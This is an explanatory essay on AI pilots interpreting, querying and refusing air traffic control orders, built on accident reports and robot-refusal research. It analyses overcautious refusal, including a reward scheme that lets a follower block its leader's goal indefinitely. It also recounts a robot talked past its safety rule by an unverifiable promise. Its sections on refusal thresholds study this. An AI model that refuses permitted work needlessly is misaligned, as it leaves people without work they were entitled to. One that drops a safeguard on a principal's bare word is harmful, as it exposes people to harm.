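In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine language models act as the controller. They transcribed 36 exchanges between controllers and the pilot of a small Cessna flying around San Francisco Bay. Each model received the pilot's real messages one at a time and wrote the controller's replies. Varying the prompts and other conditions produced 19,440 replies, and another language model graded 4,500 of them from 1 to 5.

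The models averaged about 4.1 for handling call signs but only 2.1 for giving an operationally correct instruction. These grades may be harsh. A human expert who regraded 180 replies scored correctness almost a point higher, though it was still the weakest quality. The models also had no live traffic or weather data, without which a human controller would struggle too. But the graded replies were the ones most like the real controller's, which favours the models.

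Mistakes also built up over the conversation. Under the most detailed prompt, a model that had answered with a bare "Roger" tended to do so again, and in one case it failed to hand the aircraft over to Hayward tower. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, it gave the handover correctly. But seeing real replies also made models more likely to add made-up winds and pressure settings.

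Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend keeping current language models out of the control loop and using them for jobs such as training or drafting routine messages. An AI pilot has an easier task because it has to understand instructions rather than invent them. It should still keep its confirmed orders in a separate record instead of relying on the conversation. A language model could turn speech into that record, and simpler software could then produce the readback from a fixed template. If the controller's message doesn't include a level, that field stays empty and the AI pilot asks for the level.

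### The Haneda collision

On the evening of 2 January 2024, a Japan Coast Guard DHC-8 carrying earthquake relief supplies was taxiing at Tokyo's Haneda airport. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Interim Report* (2024) records the exchange with the tower. At 17:45:14 the controller said, "Number one, taxi to holding point C5." A holding point is where an aircraft stops before the runway, and "number one" meant the DHC-8 was first in the take-off order. The first officer read back both parts correctly, and the captain repeated them. The controller found no error and saw the aircraft taxi towards C5.

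The captain then called for the checklist that the crew should run after receiving clearance to enter the runway. At 17:46:13 the aircraft passed the holding point. It stopped on the runway, and about 40 seconds later a landing Japan Airlines Airbus A350 hit it. Five of the six people on the DHC-8 died, and all 379 on the Airbus escaped.

The captain remembered the controller saying "line up and wait", which would have allowed the aircraft onto the runway, and later "cleared for takeoff", but the controller had said neither. The captain had also assumed that controllers were giving the relief flight priority, which seemed to explain why they had sent it to C5 while other aircraft continued to C1.

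The Japan Transport Safety Board's second interim report, *Aircraft Accident Investigation* (2025), does not yet give a cause. Investigators are studying the captain's fatigue, the fact that the captain had not flown this type of aircraft in the previous 30 days, and the lack of a rule against distracting conversation at critical moments. They also say the crew may not have confirmed with each other that no aircraft was approaching to land. Airways Magazine reports that a monitoring system displayed a warning of the runway entry, but the controllers did not notice or respond to it.

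Deng and colleagues cite Haneda as a reason to monitor readbacks automatically. But their software would probably have passed the Haneda readback, because the words matched the instruction and the misunderstanding appeared only in what the crew did next.

An AI pilot that reads back from its own record is less likely to make this error. If it had mistaken "number one" for permission to enter the runway, it would have read back "line up and wait", and the controller could have corrected it. It should also check every movement against the record. At C5, the recorded taxi clearance would end at the holding point, so the aircraft would stop there until it had a separate clearance to enter the runway.

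### Misunderstood orders per thousand flights

How many misunderstandings would get through? There is no good measured starting rate for an AI pilot, so this calculation assumes one. The full assumptions are:

- each flight receives 50 orders;
- the AI pilot misunderstands 1 order in 100;
- in 1 misunderstanding out of 10, the readback is correct anyway, as at Haneda;
- an automatic monitor catches 91% of wrong readbacks, the rate at which Deng's system correctly labelled incorrect ones;
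- the controller catches half of those the monitor misses;
- every error that someone catches is put right.

In a thousand flights, the AI pilot receives 50,000 orders and misunderstands 500. It reads back 450 of these wrongly. The monitor misses about 40 of the wrong readbacks, and the controller misses about 20 of those.

| Stage | Wrong readbacks remaining | Misunderstood despite a correct readback | Total |
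|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| After the monitor | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| After the controller | 20 | 50 | 70 |

If the AI pilot misunderstood only 1 order in 1,000, the total would fall from 70 to 7. A perfect monitor would reduce it only to 50. If reading back from the stored record cut the share of hidden misunderstandings from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, the total would fall to about 27 with the original monitor and controller, a larger reduction than a perfect monitor would achieve.

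The result probably overrates the controller, since a digit that is hard for software to make out may be hard for a person too. If the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of correct readbacks, it would raise about 990 false alarms per thousand flights and catch about 410 real errors. That is about one unnecessary query per flight, which seems tolerable, but ten per flight would congest the frequency.

### Asking again

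When the AI pilot is unsure of part of a message, it should ask about that part and keep to its last confirmed clearance until it gets an answer. Asking "Say again level" is quicker than asking for the whole message, and lets the controller know which part was unclear. The more serious a mistake would be, the less doubt is needed to justify a query. The pilot should query an altitude if there is even a 2% chance it has the wrong one, but it doesn't need to query a garbled greeting.

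Keeping to the last clearance means different things in different phases of flight:

| Situation | What the aircraft does while it waits |
|---|---|
| Taxiing, unsure whether it may enter a runway | Stops at the holding point |
| Climbing or descending, unsure of a new level | Continues to the last confirmed level and stays there |
| Cruising, unsure of a new level or heading | Keeps its present level and route |
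| On final approach, unsure whether it may land | Continues to a height fixed in advance, then goes around |
| Unsure of part of an urgent order | Starts the part it understood, if that looks safe, and asks for the rest |

The last row covers an order cut off by noise, such as "turn left immediately, heading two". The direction is clear, so the AI pilot starts a left turn and asks for the heading. If the controller doesn't answer, it asks again, then tries another channel, and eventually treats the silence as a loss of contact.

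Suppose noise covers one digit of the order to descend from 35,000 feet, and the AI pilot receives "descend flight level three", a crackle, and "zero". The order could mean 300, 310, 320, 330 or 340. The AI pilot stays at 35,000 feet and says, "Say again level." The controller answers, "Three one zero," and the AI pilot reads it back. It has now understood the order, which would take it through the level of the aircraft at 33,000 feet.

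## Testing an order for danger before carrying it out

Before the AI pilot acts on the order to descend to 31,000 feet, it runs a harm check, a test of whether carrying out an order would endanger people. The order should fail this check because of the traffic at 33,000 feet. Danger is only one of several reasons not to carry out an order, and the AI pilot needs to know which reason applies.

### Five conditions for accepting an order

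*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes software that lets a robot decide whether to accept a spoken instruction. The paper lists five conditions for accepting one, which apply to an order to descend as follows.

| Condition | Question for the robot | Example of a descent order that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Do I know how to do this? | It names an arrival procedure missing from the aircraft's database |
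| Capacity | Am I physically able to do it, now and normally? | It requires 5,000 feet a minute from an aircraft that can manage 3,000 |
| Goal priority and timing | Can I do it right now? | It arrives while the aircraft is escaping from other traffic |
| Social role and obligation | Does my role oblige me to do it? | It comes from a dispatcher, or from a centre not yet in charge |
| Normative permissibility | Would it violate a principle? | It leads through another aircraft's level |

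If the problem with an order is knowledge, capacity or timing, the AI pilot can give the ordinary reply, "unable", without judging whether the order is dangerous. It is useful for the controller to know whether the aircraft is unable to comply only now or is normally unable to, because an aircraft that cannot descend quickly due to a temporary fault may manage it later, but one that can never do so needs a different plan.

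The conditions on role and permissibility meet in one inference rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot, φ is the result someone wants, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The robot adopts the result as a goal if it is obliged to bring it about and is not permitted to leave it undone.

Whether the robot must pursue a goal depends on who gives the order. A supervisor can oblige it to pursue any goal outside a reserved set, and an administrator can oblige it to pursue the reserved ones. For an AI pilot, a controller resembles a supervisor, and switching off the harm check should be a reserved goal. An aircraft needs more than these two roles, so the AI pilot needs the fuller ranking in the authority table.

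*Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes a subtler mistake, in which a contractor asks a robot for one more plank and the robot tears one off the neighbour's fence. The contractor was entitled to ask, but the request did not authorise every way of fulfilling it. Likewise, a clearance to descend does not permit an aircraft to exceed its maximum speed on the way down.

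The robot is allowed to leave a goal undone if the goal is unsafe, which Briggs and Scheutz define as possibly harming any agent, including the robot itself. An AI pilot would need to replace "possibly" with a probability of harm. Any descent could harm someone, so a pilot that applied the definition literally would refuse every descent, much as it would under strict priority.

### "I will catch you"

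Briggs and Scheutz tested their rules on a Nao, a humanoid robot 23 inches tall, standing on a table. It sat down and stood up when a person told it to. When the robot was near the edge, the person told it to walk forward. The robot started its walking routine, which switched on its sonar and detected no surface ahead. It replied that it could not walk forward because there was no support. When the person repeated the order, the robot had already stored the fact that there was no support, so the order failed the permissibility condition before the walking routine started. The robot replied, "But, it is unsafe."

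The person then said, "I will catch you." The robot answered "Okay", and at the next order it walked off the edge into the person's arms.

The robot's safety rule allowed exceptions, and the promise to catch it evidently counted as one. The robot couldn't check whether the person was close enough to catch it or intended to. The promise came from the person who wanted the order carried out, so the robot had no independent evidence that walking had become safe. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, Briggs and Scheutz themselves call the robot "credulous" and note that a malicious person could have tricked it into walking off the table.

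A controller might give an AI pilot a similar assurance, such as "Traffic below is turning away, continue descent." This would usually be true, and the controller is well placed to know, but the other crew might have missed the instruction to turn. The AI pilot should lower its estimate of the danger but keep running the harm check. It can descend as far as 34,000 feet and watch for the turn on the way. If the lower aircraft has not turned by then, the AI pilot levels off at that altitude.

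The robot also discovered the edge only after starting its walking routine. An AI pilot should check an order for harm before reading it back, because the controller will treat the readback as a commitment and may assign 35,000 feet to another aircraft.

### What the check computes

The check has to estimate several kinds of danger, over very different periods. The time horizons below are rough figures for an airliner.

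| Danger | What the AI pilot estimates | How far ahead | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain | Height above the ground along the ordered path and any escape path | A few minutes | Altimeter setting, position, errors in the map |
| Traffic | Closest approach to each aircraft | One to three minutes | Sensor errors, other pilots' intentions, undetected aircraft |
| Weather | Storms, ice and turbulence on the new path | Minutes to an hour | Storms grow and move |
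| Fuel | Fuel left on landing at the destination and the alternate | The rest of the flight | Wind, and delays still to come |
| Aircraft limits | Speed, stress and climb performance at the present weight | Seconds to minutes | Undetected faults, wrong weight |
| People below | Where the aircraft would come down if it failed, and how many people are there | Until it has passed them | How many people are outdoors |

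The last row matters most for drones and air taxis flying low over cities. For an airliner in cruise, one order to change level hardly affects it.

Software for the traffic row already exists. NASA's DAIDALUS, an open-source library for unmanned aircraft, projects the paths of all the aircraft from their positions and velocities. It then divides the possible headings, speeds, climb rates and altitudes into bands that would or would not cause a conflict. It can allow for sensor errors and for how quickly the aircraft can turn or climb, and it calculates the last moment at which a manoeuvre would still prevent the conflict. In the descent, 34,000 feet should be in a clear band and 31,000 feet in a conflict band, because the aircraft would have to pass through the traffic to reach 31,000 feet.

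NASA has formally verified the algorithms, proving mathematically that they meet their specification. The proofs cannot show that the sensor data are right. DAIDALUS also assumes that other aircraft will keep flying straight, so it would show a conflict even if a controller had just told the lower aircraft to turn.

An AI pilot that predicted only the ordered path would therefore refuse some descents that it could safely begin. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, took a more flexible approach on a modified F-16. Their software repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight, from wherever the aircraft is now. It calculates this margin:

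margin = min( smallest distance to a limit during the backup manoeuvre, safety margin at its end )

While the margin is positive, the aircraft can still escape, and the pilot's commands pass through unchanged. As the margin approaches zero, the software mixes in more of the backup manoeuvre, until it completely replaces the pilot's command. In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the software kept the aircraft within its limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them.

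Under this method, the AI pilot could begin any descent it could still break off. Unlike the F-16's fixed limits, traffic moves, so the margin would have to allow for what the other aircraft might do. The AI pilot should also tell the controller at the start that it may have to stop at 34,000 feet.

Systems that prevent collisions with the ground act much later. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a good intervention is "timely and aggressive", because intervening early interrupts the pilot and damages trust. Late action suits an emergency pull-up, but an AI pilot should refuse a dangerous order early, because a controller who learns of the problem late has less time to move other aircraft.

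The check must also detect when it cannot work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements for an automatic ground collision avoidance system, which must not start a recovery if one of its supporting subsystems has failed, if the aircraft is too slow, or during a landing. The pilot then has to avoid the ground without it. If nobody is aboard, an AI pilot whose harm check has failed should probably report the failure, rely more on the controller and the remote pilot, and land soon.

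### A wrong number from a real controller

On 23 May 2022, an Airbus A320 from Stockholm was approaching Paris-Charles de Gaulle in heavy rain. The controller cleared it to descend and gave the crew an altimeter setting of 1011 hectopascals instead of 1001. Crews enter this air pressure setting so that the altimeter shows the right altitude. The error put the aircraft's path about 280 feet too low, according to *Serious incident to the AIRBUS A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024), a report by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

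A ground proximity warning sounded in the tower. FlightGlobal reports that the controller took nine seconds to tell the crew, and by then the aircraft was 122 feet above the ground. The crew did not hear the call. They abandoned the landing only because they could not see the runway, and the aircraft came within 6 feet of the ground, 0.9 nautical miles short of the runway. They flew the second approach with the same wrong setting but saw the ground early enough to correct their path.

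The aircraft's own terrain warning system gave no alert, although it was working as designed. BEA found that neither the airline nor the manufacturer required the crew to check the setting against another source.

This order could have passed every check described so far. The controller was genuine, a readback of 1011 would have matched the instruction, and the descent would have looked safe on an altimeter with the wrong setting. A harm check must not depend on a figure that came with the order it is testing. The AI pilot could compare the setting with the airport's recorded weather broadcast, and its barometric altitude with its satellite position and radio altimeter. An error of 280 feet close to the ground should be large enough to notice.

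### How often a refusal would be right

Dangerous orders are rare, so even an accurate check can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 order in 100,000 is dangerous and the check catches 99% of those. The table shows the results for 10 million orders at two false alarm rates.

| | 0.1% of safe orders cause a false alarm | 1 safe order in a million causes a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
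| Dangerous orders | 100 | 100 |
| Dangerous orders refused | 99 | 99 |
| Safe orders refused | About 10,000 | About 10 |
| Refusals that are right | About 1 in 100 | About 9 in 10 |

The fleet in the earlier example, which receives 50,000 orders a day, would refuse about 50 safe orders a day at the higher rate and about one every 20 days at the lower rate. Improving the catch rate from 99% to 100% would hardly change either share.

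*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars, where most alarms can be false even if the detector is good, because collisions are rare. Air traffic controllers' warning systems have this problem too. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in American en-route centres were unnecessary. Around airports the figures were 44% and 61%. In an extreme case from West Africa, reported in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts as false.

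People may turn off a warning system that gives false alarms. In 1997 a Korean Air Boeing 747 hit a hill about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300* explains that the airport's low-altitude warning system had produced so many nuisance alerts that it was restricted to a one-mile-wide ring more than 50 miles from the airport. Investigators concluded that without this restriction, the system would have given 64 seconds' warning. They mainly blamed the crew's handling of the approach, but counted the restriction as a contributing factor.

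False alarms do not always make people careless. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts, 47% of them false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones, and often acted before the alert sounded. This finding is less reassuring about an AI pilot's mistaken refusals, because they leave the aircraft where the controller did not want it. After a false alert, the controller can look at the screen and carry on.

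An AI pilot could cut false alarms by refusing an order only when two checks both flag it as dangerous. If each check wrongly flags 0.1% of safe orders, and their errors are independent, both will flag only one safe order in a million. Together they would catch 98% of dangerous orders, since an order that either check missed would not be refused. But two checks that used the same wrong altimeter setting would not have independent errors, and both would have missed the danger in Paris.

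### The threshold for refusing

An AI pilot can be right to refuse an order that is probably safe. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) describes a bank that declines a large card payment, although it is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraud would cost far more than annoying a customer. The same reasoning gives an AI pilot a threshold for how probable danger must be before it refuses an order.

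Let *H* be the loss from obeying a dangerous order, *C* the loss from refusing a safe one, and *p* the probability that the order is dangerous. For now, we assume that a correct decision causes no loss.

| | The order is safe | The order is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0 | *H* |
| Refuse | *C* | 0 |

The expected cost of obeying is *pH*, and the expected cost of refusing is (1 − *p*)*C*. The AI pilot should therefore refuse when:

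*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*H* + *C*) > *C*, so the rule is to refuse when:

*p* > *C* / (*H* + *C*)

Elkan warns that people often measure such harms from inconsistent baselines. Assigning zero harm to a correct refusal is an example, because refusing disrupts the controller's plan even when the order is dangerous. The formula still works if *H* means the extra harm from obeying a dangerous order rather than refusing it.

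In quiet airspace, *C* is tiny because the aircraft stays where it is, no other aircraft needs its level, and the controller has time to find another solution. If a needless refusal has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a collision, *C* is about a millionth of *H*, and the AI pilot should refuse whenever the probability of danger is above about 1 in a million. An alarm from the cruder check in the example, which is right 1 time in 100, would be more than enough reason to refuse.

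In dense traffic, *C* is much larger, because the controller may already have given this aircraft's level to another. Discussing the refusal also occupies a frequency that other aircraft need for instructions. At the earlier calculation's rate of 70 undetected misunderstandings in 50,000 orders, if ten of those aircraft need new orders, there is about a 1.4% chance that at least one order is misunderstood without anyone noticing. Most misunderstandings do not cause collisions, but the refusal has added risk for people the original order did not involve.

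Suppose another aircraft is already climbing towards 35,000 feet, and a needless refusal has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a collision. *C* is then a fiftieth of *H*, so the threshold for refusing is 1 in 51, or about 2%. A 1% probability of danger no longer justifies refusing, but an alarm from the better check still does, because it is right about nine times in ten.

*C* should include only danger to people, since otherwise the rule would have the same weakness as the weighted sum. Designers should also set the values for a few kinds of airspace before the flight. They can keep the low, fixed risk limit as a minimum, so that the AI pilot always obeys when the risk is below it.

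### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

The threshold applies to each order separately, but a refusal affects the orders that follow. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a series of orders as a game between a leader and a follower, using the example of a blind person and a guide dog that may refuse to step into the road. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes such behaviour as more than rejecting a command, because the follower also considers the plan that the command serves.

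In each round, the leader proposes an action, which happens only if the follower obeys. An action may reach the goal, harm the leader, or do neither. The follower can tell all three apart, but the leader can recognise only those that reach the goal. If the follower disobeys, nothing changes and the leader proposes another action. The game ends when the leader reaches the goal or is harmed.

The leader gets +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for being harmed. The follower's payoffs are:

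| | Harmful action | Any other action |
|---|---|---|
| Follower obeys | −1 | 0 |
| Follower disobeys | +1 | −1 |

The follower does best by refusing harmful actions and carrying out all others. Knowing this, the leader proposes an action that reaches the goal whenever one exists, and the follower carries it out. This is an equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone. In a longer game, the leader can propose any action that might lead towards the goal and rely on the follower to block the harmful ones. If a safe path exists, they reach the goal in a finite number of rounds. Hornig and Mirsky point out that the follower needs no reward for reaching the goal, so a designer could train it on safety alone.

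But if no safe path exists, the players may be in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap. This is a set of situations in which no action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. The leader keeps proposing actions, and the follower gets +1 for each harmful one it blocks. The leader is never harmed but also never reaches the goal. The follower prefers this to reaching the goal, for which it gets no reward.

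The payoffs would also make a follower reckless if it were unsure which actions were harmful. If an action has probability *p* of being harmful, obeying has an expected payoff of −*p* and disobeying has one of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so disobeying is better only if *p* exceeds one third. An AI pilot trained with these payoffs could accept a 30% chance of a collision. To lower the threshold to 1 in 1,000, the difference between the payoffs for obeying and disobeying would have to be 999 times as large for a harmful action as for a safe one.

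### Refusing does not stop the aircraft

A guide dog that refuses to cross the road can wait on the pavement, but an aircraft that refuses an order keeps moving and burning fuel. At 450 knots, it covers 7.5 nautical miles in the next minute. Hornig and Mirsky assume that the environment does not change, which they acknowledge is untrue for a real guide dog, and for an aircraft the assumption fails in every round.

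A safety trap therefore has a time limit in the air. Suppose a cargo aircraft is circling near Barcelona with fuel for 80 minutes, and a storm covers the approach. Valencia is 30 minutes away, and the aircraft must land with 30 minutes of fuel in reserve, so it can wait 20 minutes. Every five minutes the controller offers an approach through the storm, and the AI pilot refuses. It could keep collecting points for refusing in the game, but in flight it has to leave for Valencia by the fourth refusal. If it stays longer, it may eventually have to choose between flying through the storm and running out of fuel. When the waiting starts, the fuel part of the harm check should calculate the last safe departure time, and the AI pilot should give that time to the controller.

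Waiting can also make a dangerous order safe. If the aircraft at 33,000 feet is 20 knots slower, the AI pilot's aircraft will be five nautical miles ahead after about 15 minutes, and can then descend. A refusal should therefore last only as long as the danger, and the AI pilot should repeat the check as the traffic moves.

A more urgent problem arises if a third aircraft is 40 seconds away and converging at 35,000 feet. In the game, the follower earns +1 for blocking the descent, even though staying level now leads to a collision. A realistic version would replace "everything stays as it was" with the aircraft's position after continuing on its present path, including the danger there. Refusing to descend is a decision to keep flying at 35,000 feet, so the AI pilot must run the harm check on whatever it intends to do instead of obeying.

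It also needs more choices than obeying and disobeying, and Hornig and Mirsky mention that their game could be extended to include an alternative action. Here, the partial descent to 34,000 feet would take 30 seconds, leaving 10 seconds before the third aircraft arrives.

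## When the controller, the remote pilot and the collision avoidance system disagree

Suppose the AI pilot begins the partial descent to 34,000 feet, and the aircraft at 33,000 feet unexpectedly starts to climb. The collision avoidance system issues a resolution advisory to climb. The controller's screen does not yet show the other aircraft climbing, so the controller tells the AI pilot to keep descending. At the same moment, a command to turn left, which the remote pilot sent six seconds earlier, arrives over the command link.

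The AI pilot should climb. Today's rules are clear about this, but in 2002 they were not, and two aircraft collided.

### How the system finds a conflict

Most airliners carry TCAS II, the second version of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It works independently of the controller's radar. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigators, describes how it works at cruising levels:

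1. The system sends out a radio query, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude.
2. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. Successive replies show how fast the other aircraft is approaching, climbing or descending.
3. Every second, the computer recalculates the time to closest approach, which is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed.
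4. If the two aircraft would pass too close vertically and the time falls below 48 seconds, the system issues a traffic advisory, "traffic, traffic". The crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet.
5. Below 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", which calls for 1,500 feet a minute.
6. If both aircraft have the system, the two computers coordinate, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends. If both choose the same direction at the same instant, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

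The recorded data from the 2002 collision fit these thresholds. The traffic advisory came when the aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart, and the resolution advisory came 14 seconds later, at 7.11 nautical miles. The aircraft were therefore closing at about 0.2 nautical miles a second. At that rate, their closest approach would come 49 seconds after the first advisory and 35 seconds after the second.

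Pilots have five seconds to respond to a collision avoidance advisory and should then change their vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, according to *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association. At that rate, an aircraft in level flight takes another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute. It will have climbed or descended about 740 feet by 36 seconds after the advisory, so two aircraft that both respond correctly end up nearly 1,500 feet apart vertically.

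### Japan, January 2001

On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller in Tokyo noticed that two Japan Airlines aircraft were converging. Flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing after take-off from Haneda, and flight 958, a DC-10, was cruising at 37,000 feet. The trainee meant to tell the DC-10 to descend but gave the 747's flight number. The 747's crew read the order back and began to descend.

Seconds later, the collision avoidance systems advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain kept descending, as the controller had ordered, and the DC-10's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft were descending. The trainee's supervisor then ordered "flight 957" to descend, but there was no such flight in the area.

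The 747's captain saw the DC-10 in time to push the nose down hard, and the 747 passed just beneath it. About 100 people on the 747 were injured, but all 677 people on the two aircraft survived. The trainee's order might have worked despite the wrong flight number if the DC-10 had stayed level, because the 747 would have passed below it.

According to MiGFlug's article *Überlingen*, Japan published its report on the near-collision in July 2002 and asked ICAO to make resolution advisories take precedence over controllers' instructions. Eleven days earlier, a similar disagreement had led to the collision over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people.

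### Überlingen, July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 60 passengers from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet near the town of Überlingen, on tracks that crossed at right angles.

Zurich controlled this airspace. One controller was working alone while a colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen and the direct telephone lines to other centres. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus towards Friedrichshafen, which meant moving between two workstations with separate radio frequencies. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone him eleven times.

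The BFU reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders:

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts down. In the same second, its system issues "climb, climb" and the Boeing's issues "descend, descend" |
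| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the advisory to climb. The pilot in command replies, "He is guiding us down" |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order, then reports the traffic on the right. It is on the left |
| 22 | The Boeing's system issues "increase descent" |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
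| 8 | The Tupolev's system issues "increase climb", but the aircraft continues down |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

### Why a genuine order was fatal

The controller was responsible for the Tupolev and entitled to order the descent. His order was for the right aircraft and the right level, but he gave it at least a minute too late to keep the required distance between the two aircraft. An AI pilot that checked only the controller's identity, responsibility and powers would have accepted the order.

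The order could also have passed a harm check. When he gave it, the Boeing was flying level at 36,000 feet. Software that assumed the Boeing would continue straight ahead, as DAIDALUS does, would have predicted that descending would take the Tupolev safely beneath it, but seven seconds later that assumption was wrong. A resolution advisory to climb is evidence that the other aircraft may be about to descend, so the AI pilot should discard any earlier prediction that conflicts with the advisory.

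The controller had no such evidence, because the system did not send its advisories to the ground. The Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it. The captain had been alone at the controls for the first 14 seconds while his copilot was away, and the frequency was busy. Once the controller saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

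Both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet before they met. The table compares this with what would have happened if the crews had behaved differently. The separations are approximate, and those for climbs assume the standard response from level flight.

| Boeing | Tupolev | Vertical separation when the tracks cross |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advisory and descends | Follows the advisory and climbs | 1,500 feet |
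| Ignores the advisory and stays level | Follows the controller and descends | 1,100 feet |
| Ignores the advisory and stays level | Follows the advisory and climbs | 740 feet |
| Follows the advisory and descends | Follows the controller and descends | None |

Either rule would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. When the crews follow different rules, the aircraft do not always collide, as the third row shows, but they are no longer guaranteed to move apart. The risk is greatest when the controller sends one aircraft in the same direction that the system has given the other.

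There are good reasons to give the advisory precedence over the controller. The collision avoidance system recalculates every second and instructs both aircraft at almost the same time. The Zurich radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and the controller needed nearly eight seconds to speak his first order to one aircraft. The controller still has the better view of other traffic, but this view is more useful several minutes before a conflict than in the last 35 seconds.

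### The rule since then

The Tupolev's crew did not have clear instructions. Their flight manual prohibited manoeuvring against an advisory, but it also listed correctly following the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision. The manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control. Under ICAO's procedures, pilots were to use their best judgement. The BFU counted these contradictions among the causes of the accident, and in October 2002 it recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow advisories whatever the controller said. ICAO changed its rules in November 2003, according to MiGFlug.

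IATA and EUROCONTROL set out the current division of duties. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. They tell the controller as soon as they depart from a clearance. After the collision avoidance system announces "clear of conflict", they return to their last clearance or ask for another.

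Once a pilot has reported an advisory, the controller should acknowledge it and not try to change the aircraft's path. The controller may still describe other traffic, but must not issue new instructions until the pilot reports returning to the clearance or asks for instructions. Until then, the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others that its manoeuvre affects.

Pilots may depart from an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or terrain take precedence, particularly below 2,500 feet above the ground. Seeing another aircraft is not a sufficient reason to depart from an advisory, because that aircraft may not be the one that caused it. An AI pilot with a camera needs the same restriction, since it could also identify the wrong aircraft and ignore the advisory.

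### How often pilots follow advisories

Pilots often fail to follow the rule. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using twelve months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. They judged the responses with a strict method, which compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the required one, and with a second method that allowed for the pilot's reaction time and the time an aircraft needs to change direction.

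| Time after the advisory | Followed correctly, strict method | Followed correctly, with allowances | Right direction but too weak, with allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 37.9% | 55.0% | 31.4% |
| 12 seconds | 55.1% | 53.7% | 28.4% |

Pilots complied least often with advisories to climb or descend, at most 33% of the time by either method. Not all of the non-compliant responses were dangerous. With the allowances, about 40% of pilots moved in the right direction but too weakly, and around 5% went the wrong way.

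That last figure is much lower than the 34% of aircraft that moved in the opposite direction in an earlier edition of the study. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal from the international federations of pilots and controllers (IFALPA and IFATCA), cited that edition. Michalski and Drozdowski think that the strict method may count too many responses as opposite, and the radar data are not precise enough to confirm this. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier EUROCONTROL study in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. The studies probably measured compliance too differently to show a trend.

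If each crew follows its advisory correctly 55% of the time, and independently of the other, both do so in only about 30% of encounters. Replacing one crew with an AI pilot that always follows would raise this to 55%. The AI pilot still could not rely on the other crew to follow theirs, so it would have to keep watching for a later advisory that strengthens or reverses the first. Pilots have only two and a half seconds to respond to these later advisories, and have failed to respond correctly more than half the time.

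On some airliners, Airbus already offers an autopilot function that flies the advisory automatically, and IATA and EUROCONTROL say it reduces overreaction by pilots. The crew must monitor the autopilot and take over if it does not hold the required vertical speed.

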